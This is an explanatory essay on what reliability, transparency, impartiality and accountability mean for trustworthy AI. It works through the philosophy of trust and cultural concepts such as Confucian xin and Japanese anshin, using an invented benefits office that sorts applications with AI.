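# Trustworthy AI: what reliability, transparency, impartiality and accountability mean, and how their meaning varies across cultures

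## What do trust, trustworthiness and the four qualities mean?

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that deserves the trust of the people who use it or live with its decisions. The phrase appears in government guidelines, technical standards and company policies, most of which define it by listing qualities. Four come up often: reliability, transparency, impartiality (often called fairness) and accountability. The meanings of these words are less settled. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, points out that researchers use even "trustworthiness" in two senses. Some mean a real property of a system, and others mean people's impression of it. Below, the word refers only to the property, because a system can make an excellent impression without deserving it.

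An invented case helps keep the terms apart. A city benefits office receives more applications for housing support than its staff can read. It buys an AI system that reads each application, sorts it into one of three piles (probably eligible, probably ineligible, needs a closer look) and drafts a letter for every refusal. A caseworker signs the letters, sometimes without checking the file, and the claimant sees only the letter.

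### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to act well. This definition is shortened from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), an article about people at work that AI researchers still borrow from. Trust requires vulnerability, so a claimant with savings and a paid-off house has little to trust the office with, though she can have an opinion of it. Trustworthiness is the other party's quality of deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it.

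Trust involves more than reliance, which means acting on the expectation that something will work, without thinking that it owes you anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives the example of a sleeper who misses a train because his alarm clock broke. He may be disappointed, but the clock has not betrayed him. Most philosophers accept that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about whether that factor is goodwill, moral commitment or something else. Whether a machine could supply this factor is also disputed. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), for example, expresses doubt that a tool can have commitments at all.

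People who run experiments distinguish trust from reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) explains that they use "trust" for a subjective perception and "reliance" for observable behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting a system's advice. Both usages allow for the cases that matter in the benefits office.

Trust and reliance can occur separately. A claimant who thinks the office is out to refuse her may still apply because the rent is due and there is no other office. A caseworker may be willing to leave the sorting to the system but still do the easy files herself. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how far people relied on AI systems, but not how far they trusted them. People's trust in a system may also not match its trustworthiness. The caseworker may trust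 a system that misreads handwritten payslips because the letters it drafts are so well written, and claimants may reject a system that sorts almost perfectly because they remember a scandal in the next city. An office therefore learns very little about trust by counting applications, and a survey of trust provides very little evidence of whether that trust is deserved.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

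Whether the claimant judges that the office deserves her trust depends on the characteristics she sees in it. Earlier writers had proposed anywhere from one to ten such characteristics, which Mayer and colleagues reduced to three.

Ability is the set of skills that lets a party do well in a particular domain. Skill in one domain does not guarantee skill in another, so an office that calculates rents correctly may be bad at judging whether a couple has separated. Benevolence is the extent to which the party seems to want to do good to the person who trusts it, apart from any profit in doing so. Integrity means keeping to a set of principles that this person finds acceptable. On this definition, an office that follows its rules to the letter has no integrity in the eyes of someone who thinks the rules are wrong. For example, an office may apply the same rule to two neighbours, counting the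 income of adult children who live at home. One may find the rule obvious because she believes families should support each other, while the other may find it an intrusion.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and each is a matter of degree. A kind, principled office that miscalculates payments will still leave people without money for rent. Mayer and colleagues add the trusting person's general propensity to trust, which they expect to differ with personality, upbringing and cultural background. This propensity matters most when the person knows nothing yet about the other party. They also propose that integrity matters a lot early in a relationship and benevolence later, once there has been time to observe it. The 1995 article offers these as propositions for others to test and reports no experiment.

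The model also distinguishes trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody will trust him enough to bring it. Similarly, a benefits system that always refuses applications with a missing page is predictable, but that alone doesn't give applicants a reason to trust it.

Mayer et al. modelled trust between colleagues, where the trusted party is identifiable and seems to act of its own volition, so applying the model to software takes some care. Ability transfers easily enough, since one can check how often the system sorts correctly. Benevolence and integrity fit the office better than its software, and a claimant who says she distrusts "the AI" may well mean she distrusts the people who bought it.

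### Warranted trust

Trust is warranted when it matches how trustworthy the person or system being trusted is. The caseworker who signs a letter unread has warranted trust only if the system handles that kind of file well. Distrust can also be warranted. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) associates too much trust with misuse and too little with disuse. In the office, misuse leaves eligible families without support, while disuse makes claimants wait as staff re-read thousands of files that the system had right.

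Jacovi and colleagues count trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so a match between the two is not enough. The caseworker might trust the system because its screens look expensive. Her trust may happen to fit, since a developer with money may well have built a good model too. But her trust would stay the same if the model got worse, so the match is fragile. Researchers can test for this by measuring trust before and after making the model better or worse. If trust doesn't change, it was based on something else. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) calls trust that fits "appropriate" and trust with the right cause "warranted". The looser sense, "appropriate", is the workable one for comparing whole populations, since nobody can run that test on a country.

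In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill said that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." The clients of the financier Bernard Madoff trusted him a great deal, and he stole their savings. O'Neill recommends placing and refusing trust intelligently, which requires asking what one is trusting somebody to do. She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach small children to read, for example, but not to drive the school minibus. She looks for evidence of competence, honesty and reliability. Her list leaves out benevolence, which seems right for a public office, where a claimant needs a correct decision and a true account of it, not fondness from the staff.

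O'Neill has little patience with polls. Her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* mentions a 2007 British survey in which 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists to do so. Such figures measure attitudes toward a type of person, not whether doctors deserve the 90%, and the same is true of any survey of how much a population trusts AI. In the lecture O'Neill says the polls generally show a decline in trust, while in the talk she finds little evidence of one, but her aim holds either way. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure, because those who lack it have every reason to hide the fact. Making oneself vulnerable to the other party is evidence of trustworthiness that is hard to fake. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys socks because it makes itself vulnerable to her by taking them back without questions. A benefits office could do something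 similar by reopening any refusal on request.

### The four qualities in the benefits office

*Reliability* means doing the task correctly and consistently across repeated tries, users and conditions. If the same application is submitted on Monday and again on Thursday, it should go into the correct pile both times. That has to hold whether the claimant photographs her payslips on an old phone or uploads clean copies.

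The office shows *transparency* when it discloses that it uses AI, how the system works, why the system gave a particular result, or who is responsible for it. The office can disclose one of these without the others. For example, a letter that ends "prepared with the help of AI" discloses that the office uses AI but gives the claimant no grounds to challenge the result.

*Impartiality* means treating people and viewpoints without favour, by a standard that can be stated, though stating one is difficult. The office might promise that identical files get identical results, or that wrongful refusals are equally common among citizens and recent immigrants. It can meet the first standard without meeting the second.

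Finally, *accountability* means that an identifiable party has a duty to explain its actions, submit to judgement, and bear consequences or repair the harm. In the office, this party might be a named manager who must answer an appeal, correct the decision and pay the missing months. Blaming "the system" in a letter does not identify anyone who has this duty.

Reliability corresponds roughly to ability in the 1995 model, and impartiality to integrity. Benevolence has no counterpart among the four qualities. Accountability can support trust, but it can also make trust less necessary. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, a claimant with a quick and cheap appeal needs less trust because she risks less. O'Neill argues that accountability can also give non-experts evidence to help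 them judge when to trust and when not to. An appeals process that nobody outside the office can follow would reduce the claimant's risk without providing this evidence.

The qualities can also conflict. Suppose the office must choose between two systems. One applies a dozen rules that fit on a sheet of paper and gets 9 applications in 100 wrong. The other is a large learned model that gets 5 in 100 wrong, but nobody can extract its reasons in a form that a claimant could check. Over 10,000 applications, the rules produce 900 errors and the model produces 500. If claimants who can see the rules spot and overturn half of the errors, while those facing the model overturn a tenth, both systems leave 450 people with a wrong decision. These numbers are made up, and different ones could favour either system, but they show why the choice depends on more than the accuracy of the initial decisions.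 A fluent explanation from the model would not help much unless it gave the reasons that actually produced the result.

The conflict is not inevitable. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time overall, but more often for some kinds of input than for others. With an explanation that reveals this pattern, the user can judge when to believe the model. Transparency then makes an unreliable system more useful without any change to the model.

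### Cultural context

Cultural context is the language, moral tradition, institutions and experience through which a group understands AI. It affects how people deal with a benefits office even before they think about algorithms. A claimant who grew up where officials used personal files against people may see a request for more documents as a threat, while a neighbour with the same citizenship and income sees it as a formality.

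Research on culture has nonetheless mostly compared countries, following the pattern set by Geert Hofstede's 1980 book. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) tested this approach by pooling 558 studies based on Hofstede's value scales, and found that about 80% of the variation in values lay within countries. According to a North Carolina State University release, the share due to differences between countries ranged from 16.6% for individualism to 20.8% for power distance, the readiness to accept unequal power.

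Nationality predicts little about an individual's values, as a rough calculation shows. If values follow a bell curve, a person from a country that scores higher than about five in six others will have a higher personal score than a person from an average country about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The link can be weaker still for attitudes to AI. In the nine-country survey behind *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI lay between countries, and the same calculation then gives about 56 times in 100.

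Grouping people by their values instead of their nationality gives a similar picture. Ralston, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Are societal-level values still relevant measures in the twenty-first century businessworld?*, sorted 9,147 businesspeople from 39 societies into ten clusters. In every society except Austria, even the largest cluster contained less than a third of the respondents. The data date from 2001 to 2011 and concern values at work rather than attitudes to AI, but they make it hard to believe that each country has a typical outlook that would shape its response to AI.

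Borders often matched cultures poorly even when they were first drawn. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which Britain created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Part of the case they present for using countries is still strong, because schools, media, law and government mostly do stop at the border. Whether the claimant can appeal to a court depends on the country she lives in, whatever her values. The country is therefore a reasonable unit for studying institutions but a poor one for studying beliefs, and cultural context includes both.

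An average can also hide disagreement about meaning. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the Global AI Dialogues, a study in which participants broadly agreed on accessibility as a value but interpreted it differently. Two claimants could both rate accessibility "very important", one because she wants the form in her own language and the other because she wants a person at the counter.

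## Can an AI system be trustworthy, or only reliable?

Philosophers who deny that AI can be trustworthy usually start by distinguishing betrayal from disappointment, a contrast they trace to Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*. A broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but cannot betray them. If a caseworker at a benefits office promises to read a claimant's file and then signs the refusal unread, the caseworker has wronged the claimant in a way that a frozen upload page could not. If trust always carries a risk of betrayal, the office's sorting system can be trustworthy only if it could betray somebody.

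Baier's own wording is less strict. She wrote that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers ignore "or at least let down". The philosopher Zac Cogley describes feeling betrayed as the sense that someone has ruptured an important relationship, and he finds the clearest cases of trust between friends, romantic partners, and parents and children. A claimant has no such relationship with a caseworker she has never met, so she may feel let down without feeling betrayed. Betrayal may therefore be too demanding a test even for trust between people.

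### Ryan's argument

Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives the fullest version of the case against trustworthy AI. It runs roughly like this:

1. Anything that deserves trust must be the sort of thing one can trust.
2. Trusting someone with a task involves confidence that they will do it, belief in their competence, vulnerability if they fail, the possibility of betrayal, and an expectation that they will act from goodwill or from a commitment to us.
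3. People can be confident in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it.
4. AI has no feelings, so it cannot act from goodwill.
5. AI cannot bear responsibility, so it cannot make a commitment or betray anyone.
6. We can therefore rely on AI, but we cannot trust it, and it cannot be trustworthy.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, part of which one established theory of trust rejects. On the *rational account*, trusting someone means calculating whether they will do what we expect, whatever their motives. An AI system easily meets this standard. Ryan replies that the rational account describes reliance rather than trust, and he borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but they don't trust him,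 so he could disappoint them but not betray them.

Ryan also draws on Onora O'Neill, who notes that people sometimes trust those with a poor record. Otherwise, nobody could sign a peace treaty with a party that had broken an earlier one. She adds that competent judges with the same evidence should agree on how reliable someone is, but may reasonably differ over whether to trust that person. If that is right, trust cannot just be a prediction from past performance.

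The *affective account* also requires goodwill. A friend should keep my secret because he cares about me, and the thought that I am counting on him should move him. Ryan argues that a program can imitate this response but that nothing matters to it. He restricts his argument to narrow AI, systems built for specific tasks. Many current systems are far more general and can talk fluently about caring, but this doesn't settle premise 4, which concerns whether they feel anything.

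The *normative account* adds a commitment to do what one ought to do, which requires judgement as well as obedience. Ryan imagines a friend who confides that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. The person he tells should call the police, even though the friend may feel betrayed. A trusted party must be able to see when breaking a confidence is right, and must be someone we can properly blame for breaking one wrongly. Much of Ryan's support for premise 5 concerns who should answer for harm. He thinks it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decision. That is a good reason to hold the carmaker responsible, but it doesn't by itself show that no machine could ever share the responsibility.

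One of Ryan's own examples fits awkwardly with his sharp distinction between betrayal and disappointment. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines ordering the robot chauffeur of a self-driving car to drive through a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses. Tavani says he would feel let down, but he grants that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no choice. Ryan classes this as disappointment, but Baier's sentence places being "let down" between betrayal and disappointment. Ryan can still answer that the feeling is a mistake, like resenting a locked door.

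### "Conceptual nonsense" and misplaced blame

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea "conceptual nonsense" in 2019, arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He described the story around it as "a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, takes up Metzinger's phrase and asks what harm this conceptual nonsense might do.

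Freiman argues that calling an AI system trustworthy misplaces responsibility. People who do so may start to treat the system as a moral agent and assign it duties it cannot bear, while those who design, audit and maintain it escape moral and legal scrutiny. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson expects some companies to encourage this, and warns that malicious actors will try to avoid liability by pointing to their software's autonomy or consciousness (Durán and Pozzi, 2025, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*).

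Freiman supports this claim about the word's effect on people with conceptual argument, not experiments. It seems plausible, but changing the word may not help much. A letter that says "our reliable system found you ineligible" hides the manager's role just as well as one that says "our trustworthy system". Ryan wants researchers to say "reliable AI" instead, but Freiman expects this campaign to fail because "trustworthy AI" has already spread through policy and industry, and the field has more pressing problems. He would rather ethicists studied why people distrust AI, since distrust often shows who has gained power over whom.

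### Obligations that come from a function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) try to keep trustworthiness distinct from reliability without requiring machines to have feelings. They argue that we can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy even if we know it has no will of its own. They are also dissatisfied with the usual lists of qualities (safe, fair, explainable and so on), because a list doesn't explain why anything belongs on it.

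They consider Katherine Hawley's view that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. If a machine's commitments come from its design, a cancer detector whose designers left out the most common tumours would keep all its commitments while missing those tumours. A self-driving car that took on no commitments, and so ignored a request to drive to City Hall, would break none either, yet neither machine looks trustworthy.

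Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they derive an artefact's obligations from its functions. A *design function* is what the maker intended the thing to do. An *etiological function* is something useful that earlier things of the same kind did, which helps explain why the kind still exists. Pumping blood is the etiological function of a heart, and cutting is both the design function and the etiological function of a knife. When the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority. Simion and Kelp can therefore fault the cancer detector, since such detectors have stayed in use because they find tumours.

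On this definition, trustworthiness comes in degrees. A system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its functional obligations in that task, and less trustworthy the weaker that disposition is. It is true to call a system "trustworthy" without qualification when it comes close enough to the maximum on the tasks that matter in the conversation, which depend partly on the speakers' practical interests.

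Suppose the vendor designed the benefits office's system for typed payslips, so it puts any application with a handwritten one in the "probably ineligible" pile. The system is working as designed. But suppose offices keep buying such systems because earlier ones picked out eligible people from all kinds of messy paperwork. Judged by what those earlier systems did, this one is malfunctioning, even though it meets the vendor's specification.

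Another obligation may be to explain the decision in the refusal letters. Simion and Kelp think that an AI that scores creditworthiness plausibly has to be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know why they were rejected to do better next time. A refused claimant has a similar need. But they think many of the workings of a diagnostic system can stay unexplained to patients, who would understand little of them anyway. The theory gives a reason for requiring explanations from some systems and not others, which a list cannot do. It also implies that a director thinking about the backlog can truthfully call the system trustworthy while a claimant thinking about wrongful refusals truthfully denies it.

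Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, considers it uncharitable to object that machines can't have obligations, since the obligations in question are of the kind a heart has to pump blood. His own objection concerns which functions count. A cancer detector has a *representational* function, because its job is to get something right about the world. Most AI systems have functions that are at least partly *practical*. The function of YouTube's recommender, for example, is to keep people watching, and researchers have linked it to the spread of conspiracy videos.

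If practical functions count, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, which Carter finds unacceptable. If only representational functions count, most AI systems fail the test, whatever their merits. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote useful computer programs, would be classed with the recommender. Carter calls these worries "quibbles" with a promising theory, but they seem more serious in the case of the benefits office. Its system has a representational job (working out who qualifies) and practical ones (writing letters and shortening the queue). If offices kept renewing the contract because the letters discouraged appeals, discouraging appeals would become part of the system's function. Simion and Kelp could reply that only benefits to claimants count, but then the system's obligations would depend on a moral judgement about whose benefit matters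 as well as on its function.

### Reasons to keep the word

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, think that comparing definitions of trust has reached a stalemate. Philosophers disagree about what the word means and which relationships it covers, so no example can decide between the definitions. Zanotti and colleagues instead ask what the notion of trustworthy AI is useful for.

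Defenders of the term "trustworthy AI" argue that it covers performance and also ethical demands that "reliable" leaves out. An AI system for detecting skin cancer may match doctors in tests and still do worse on dark skin, and nobody may be able to reconstruct how it reached a diagnosis. We want such a system to be accurate, but also fair, reasonably transparent and under human oversight.

Zanotti and colleagues answer the charge of nonsense by separating trust in AI from trust in people. Both kinds of trust require reliability, but also some assurance beyond a good track record for the person who is vulnerable. Someone climbing a rickety ladder held by a colleague is at risk, but can count on the colleague's moral obligation not to let them fall on purpose. With an AI system, the assurance is supposed to come from the values and ethical limits that people build into it. Zanotti and colleagues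 don't extend this account to lifts and thermostats, which are less autonomous and less opaque, and which rarely make decisions with such large effects on people's lives.

Some of this depends on a narrow reading of "reliable". If reliability means doing the task correctly across users and conditions, then a detector that fails on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and we don't need another term to describe the problem. Opacity and oversight are harder to fit under reliability, but the comparison with Jessie is weaker there, because Jessie knows about the obligation and software does not. A fairness constraint in software reassures a claimant only if somebody has tested it. Ryan would say that she is then trusting the tester.

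In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 conference abstract, Duncan Purves, Sturm and Madock avoid part of this problem by treating an AI system as a complex system embedded in an institution, not just as software. They consider only decisions about whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm, like those the benefits office makes. On their account, a trustworthy system of this sort is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence of both.

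The abstract says the paper will explain fairness, accountability and transparency in these terms, but doesn't give the details. In the office, fairness could mean responding to the right facts, so that a disabled child affects the decision and a foreign surname doesn't. Transparency would supply public evidence. Accountability would contribute to both, since an appeal brings neglected facts to the office's attention and leaves a record that outsiders can inspect. This explains why these qualities would make a system worthy of trust, which simply listing them doesn't do.

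It is hard to say which part of the system responds to the moral facts. If the software does so merely by producing the right outputs, this seems to be only reliability. If the staff do it, the trustworthy party seems to be the office. Purves and colleagues want to avoid both conclusions. Their argument is strongest where software and staff decide together, and weaker where the caseworker signs whatever the system drafts.

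### Trust as not checking

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust in which a person stops questioning whether something will do its job. This doesn't require goodwill or responsiveness in the thing trusted. A climber who trusts her rope stops thinking about whether it will hold, and someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the events it lists without checking them. The caseworker who signs letters unread trusts the sorting system in this way.

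Nguyen's account fits how people talk about ropes, brakes and software, and it makes Ryan's first premise less of an obstacle, since people can trust an object in this sense. But a climber can trust a frayed rope as unquestioningly as a sound one, so we cannot tell from the attitude alone which rope deserves trust.

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar idea measurable. He starts from reliance, which everyone agrees people can have on AI, and treats trust as one of its properties. On his view, all reliance involves some trust, and the amount rises as the user monitors the system less or grows more confident that it will succeed. This replaces an earlier view he developed with colleagues, that trust begins when monitoring stops. Durán and Pozzi had objected that plain reliance doesn't need constant monitoring either, so a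 lack of monitoring could not mark where trust begins. The new view avoids this objection because it treats trust as a matter of degree and doesn't need a point where trust begins.

Ferrario describes Bob, a lung specialist who uses AI to read X-rays. Bob's reliance on the system is *appropriate* if he follows it when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong. He manages this only by searching technical documents and interrupting colleagues for second opinions. His colleagues rely on the system just as appropriately with far less effort. Their reliance is more *efficient*, which according to Ferrario means they trust the system more. Their reliance is also *calibrated* if the system's actual capabilities cause it, which is much the same condition that Jacovi and colleagues set for warranted trust. A trustworthy system is one whose capabilities give people reason to rely on it with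 little checking.

Researchers could apply this measure in the benefits office by recording how many files each caseworker opens and how many wrong refusals each one misses. The measure works less well for claimants. A claimant without access to the system cannot monitor it, even if she expects a bad outcome. Her low confidence should lower the figure, but by how much depends on how people form such expectations. Ferrario says this question still needs work and that nobody has yet tested the quantitative model systematically.

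### A system that cannot do the harm

Suppose the office's system can read applications and draft letters but has no access to payment records. In three years it has never wrongly cut off anyone's housing support, because it can't do so without that access. Next month a new version will get access. Is the present system trustworthy with payments?

Ryan would say that the system isn't trustworthy, as he would of any AI, and the case is even clearer than that of Potter's employer. The employer could mistreat his staff but refrains because he fears the consequences, while the system cannot act otherwise. The office can rely on that inability as it relies on a locked door. Zanotti and colleagues would probably say that the question doesn't arise yet, because they connect trust with risk and doubt that trust can occur without it.

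The case is awkward for Simion and Kelp. If the system has an obligation not to cut people off wrongly, its inability to cut anyone off guarantees that it will comply, and a guarantee looks like the strongest possible disposition to comply. The system would then count as fully trustworthy on this point merely because it lacks the ability. Their objection to the car that makes no commitments doesn't help them, because that car fails at its job and the sorter does its job well. They could instead say that a sorter has no payment function and therefore no such obligation. That seems the better answer, but it would mean the office could not cite the three clean years as a sign of trustworthiness.

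On Nguyen's account, a caseworker who has stopped wondering about payments does trust the system. This does no harm for now, but the habit could outlast the safeguard that makes it harmless. On Ferrario's account, little monitoring is reasonable today because of an objective fact about the system, so the checks have to come back once that fact changes.

Purves and colleagues' account is the most useful for judging this case. A system that does no harm because it lacks the ability has not shown that it can handle payments competently or that it responds to the facts that ought to govern them, such as a family's rent being due on Friday. Its clean record is therefore no evidence of how the new version will behave. The record may still count in favour of the office if somebody there deliberately withheld access until the system's performance justified it.

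### Which disagreements matter

Much of the dispute is about words. Ryan wants reliable systems and trustworthy organisations, while Zanotti and colleagues want systems that are reliable, fair, transparent and supervised. An office that fully met one side's demands would also meet most of the other's. Ferrario and Ryan are closer still. Both put reliance at the centre, and they differ mainly over whether "trust" is a good name for reliance with little checking. Speakers of languages that divide up the idea of trust differently may also draw the line between "reliable" and "trustworthy" elsewhere.

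The question of who owes the claimant something has practical consequences. Suppose the system misreads her handwritten payslip, the caseworker signs the letter and she loses her flat. Durán and Pozzi describe several philosophers who defend trust in AI by attributing a minimal kind of agency to it. One group compares AI to the Berlin key, which helps keep a building secure because its owner cannot take it out of the lock without locking the door. Durán and Pozzi ask whether such an agent would be as responsible as a human one. If the system bore even some of the blame, the vendor might argue for a smaller share.

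Philip Nickel avoids this by separating what an obligation is about from who bears it. He argues that a doctor who lets an AI system settle a question gives it some of her discretion and expects it to work as it should, but its designers have the duty to make it do so. Margit Sutrop goes further and holds that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions behind it. Both views keep a human answerable for the flat, though Durán and Pozzi point out that developers cannot always foresee what a learning system will do, which is one source of the "responsibility gap". Simion and Kelp's theory does not settle who is answerable. It implies that the system failed to meet an obligation, but so does a failing heart, and nobody blames the heart, so the claimant would still need another principle to work out whom to sue.

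An inspector would also examine different things under each theory. On Simion and Kelp's account, she would test how well the software does the job offices keep buying it to do, including reading handwritten payslips. On Ferrario's account, she would watch whether caseworkers check the files that need checking. On the account by Purves and colleagues, she would examine the whole arrangement, from the sorting to the public evidence that it works. If the software handles typed payslips perfectly but the caseworker never opens the handwritten files, a test on typed payslips alone would miss the fault that led to the claimant losing her home.

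## Do other languages and traditions mean the same thing by trustworthiness?

Baier, Ryan and their critics mostly argue in English, and their arguments depend heavily on English words such as "trust", "rely", "betray" and "let down". Other languages draw different distinctions. In early Chinese texts, the character *xin* 信 can mean "to believe", "what is truly so" or "straightforward". Translators of the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, have tried "trust", "truthfulness", "trustworthiness" and "making good on one's word". *Xin, Trust, and Confucius’ Ethics* (Wee 2011) argues that *xin* doesn't quite match "trust". Researchers who ask people in several languages whether an AI system is trustworthy may therefore be asking slightly different questions.

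### Xin and cheng

Confucius compared a person without xin to a carriage without a yoke (*Analects* 2.22). The character combines the signs for "person" and "speech", and Wee thinks xin is mainly about keeping verbal commitments. Sung (2020), in *Xin*, thinks it covers more. She points to *Analects* 19.10, where a superior person must be xin before he works the people hard or criticises his lord. Otherwise the people would think him harsh, and his lord would take the criticism for slander. What he has to show depends on his role towards each, and he can show it through his conduct as well as his words.

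Sung concludes that people who are xin make sure that how they present themselves matches how they are, when they can reasonably expect their audience to respond well to the presentation. Whether a shopkeeper who puts up posters in favour of ethically sourced food is xin depends on whether she supports it, even if no customer reads the posters. Sincere belief is not enough, since someone who wrongly believes she is devout still misleads people by presenting herself that way. Literal truth is not enough either. Someone who tells her colleagues she is a vegetarian, knowing they will assume she has ethical reasons, should add that she does it for her health.

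The caseworker who signs refusal letters unread fails this test even when every refusal is correct. Her signature implies that she has considered the letter, and the office can expect claimants to respect it more for that reason. A checklist of system properties would miss the problem, because the software sorted the files properly. To be xin, the office would have to make her read the files or take her name off the letters. If the fluent wording makes claimants think somebody studied their case closely, the office should correct them before they decide whether to appeal.

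Sung contrasts this with recent philosophy in English. Russell Hardin holds that trustworthy people do what those who trust them want, and Karen Jones that they treat being counted on as a compelling reason to act. Both accounts start with somebody who already depends on the trustworthy person, whereas xin starts with respect for people who still have to decide whom to depend on and have limited access to the facts. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, a Confucian office would have a duty to help make claimants' trust warranted.

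Xin does not guarantee good conduct. Sung grants that a man who openly presents his racist views to people who like them is xin towards that audience, and she suggests this may be why Confucius warned that xin can be dangerous (17.8). An office that promised the mayor it would be tough on claimants, and kept its promise, would also be xin towards the mayor.

*Cheng* 誠, usually translated as "sincerity" or "wholeheartedness", is a related virtue. Rogacz (2022) reconstructs it as a virtue of both rulers and ruled, which directs them towards the common good and keeps a just political system stable. On this view, the claimant owes the office honesty about her income, and the office owes her sincerity in return. An office could publish accurate figures and still lack *cheng* if its managers hoped that the long form would deter people from applying.

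Both are virtues of people and governments. Sung limits xin to competent communicators who can form reasonable expectations about their audience, which excludes young children. This presumably excludes a sorting program too, so the demand applies to the office.

### Anzen and anshin

Japanese speakers often pair *anzen* (safety) with *anshin* (reassurance, or peace of mind). The ordinary Japanese word for trust is *shinrai*, but this pair distinguishes how safe a thing is from how people feel about it. Kikkawa, Shirato and colleagues (2003), in *The Pursuit of Informed Reassurance ('An-shin' in Society) and Technological Safety ('An-zen')*, examined how newspapers used the two words and how experts defined them. They argued that better technology can produce safety but that reassurance also requires attention to psychology, and they recommended aiming for "informed reassurance".

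The Science Council of Japan's *Fostering a Sense of Reassurance in Engineering Systems* (2023) argues that *anshin* (reassurance) does not simply follow from *anzen* (safety). Engineers have sometimes assumed that it does, which the council considers a rough argument. The council observes that reassurance varies from person to person, can be excessive and tends to spread to others. It therefore treats meeting the safety goals as a precondition and lists what else reassurance needs. Some needs concern the system, such as an interface people can understand and an explanation of its shortcomings. Others concern what surrounds the system, and include trust in the person in charge, support for users, compensation and courts. The council also expects users to ask themselves whether their sense of reassurance rests on correct knowledge.

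A claimant may know that the office's system gets 95 files in 100 right and still worry, because she doesn't know whom to call if hers is one of the other five. A named caseworker, a phone number and a promise of back payment would help her without any change to the software.

The council's list also includes a friendly interface that reduces fear. In a benefits office this could do harm, because a warmly worded refusal may soothe a claimant who ought to appeal. The precondition about safety goals is meant to prevent this, but it only works if somebody checks the refusals themselves as carefully as the tone of the letters.

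### Trust and assurance in Japan and the United States

People can also feel secure because they know the other party has reasons to behave well. Toshio and Midori Yamagishi based their 1994 survey comparison of Japan and the United States on the distinction between *trust*, an expectation that people in general, including strangers, will act well, and *assurance*, which rests on stable relationships and sanctions for cheating. Potter's sexist employer gives his staff assurance because he fears the law, but he gives them no reason to trust him. In his Japanese writing, Toshio Yamagishi calls assurance *anshin* and contrasts it with trust, whereas the Science Council treats trust in the person in charge as one source of *anshin*.

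The distinction helps with an old puzzle about trust in Japan and the United States. Yamagishi writes in *Cross-societal experimentation on trust* that people generally believe trust is high in Japanese society, especially in business. Yet observers such as Alexis de Tocqueville and Francis Fukuyama credited Americans with high general trust, and the 1994 survey also found more of it among Americans. Both impressions could be right if long-standing relationships give Japanese people so much assurance that they have less need to trust strangers.

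Yamagishi and his colleagues later tested parts of the theory in the laboratory. In *Trust and commitment under social uncertainty*, Yamagishi, Watabe and colleagues (1996) found that greater doubt about whether a partner would exploit them (social uncertainty) led people to commit to particular partners. People with low general trust did so more often than people with high general trust, but a third prediction failed. In *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe found support for the first two predictions in experiments in both countries. This is decent evidence for the mechanism between people, but the experiments did not test how people respond to software.

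The blog post *377. Trust in Japan and the US* (2018) suggests that the "generalized trust" in American surveys may mostly be reliance on contracts and reputation. The post offers no new data, but the worry is reasonable. Someone who agrees that most people can be trusted might be thinking of the courts, in which case the survey would have recorded assurance as trust.

In the benefits office, the distinction matters most when the system replaces a familiar caseworker. Suppose a claimant has dealt with the same caseworker for ten years and knows he would be ashamed to let her down. She loses that assurance when the system replaces him, but a checklist would record only the gain in accuracy. A cheap, enforceable right of appeal could replace some of the lost assurance.

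### Ubuntu

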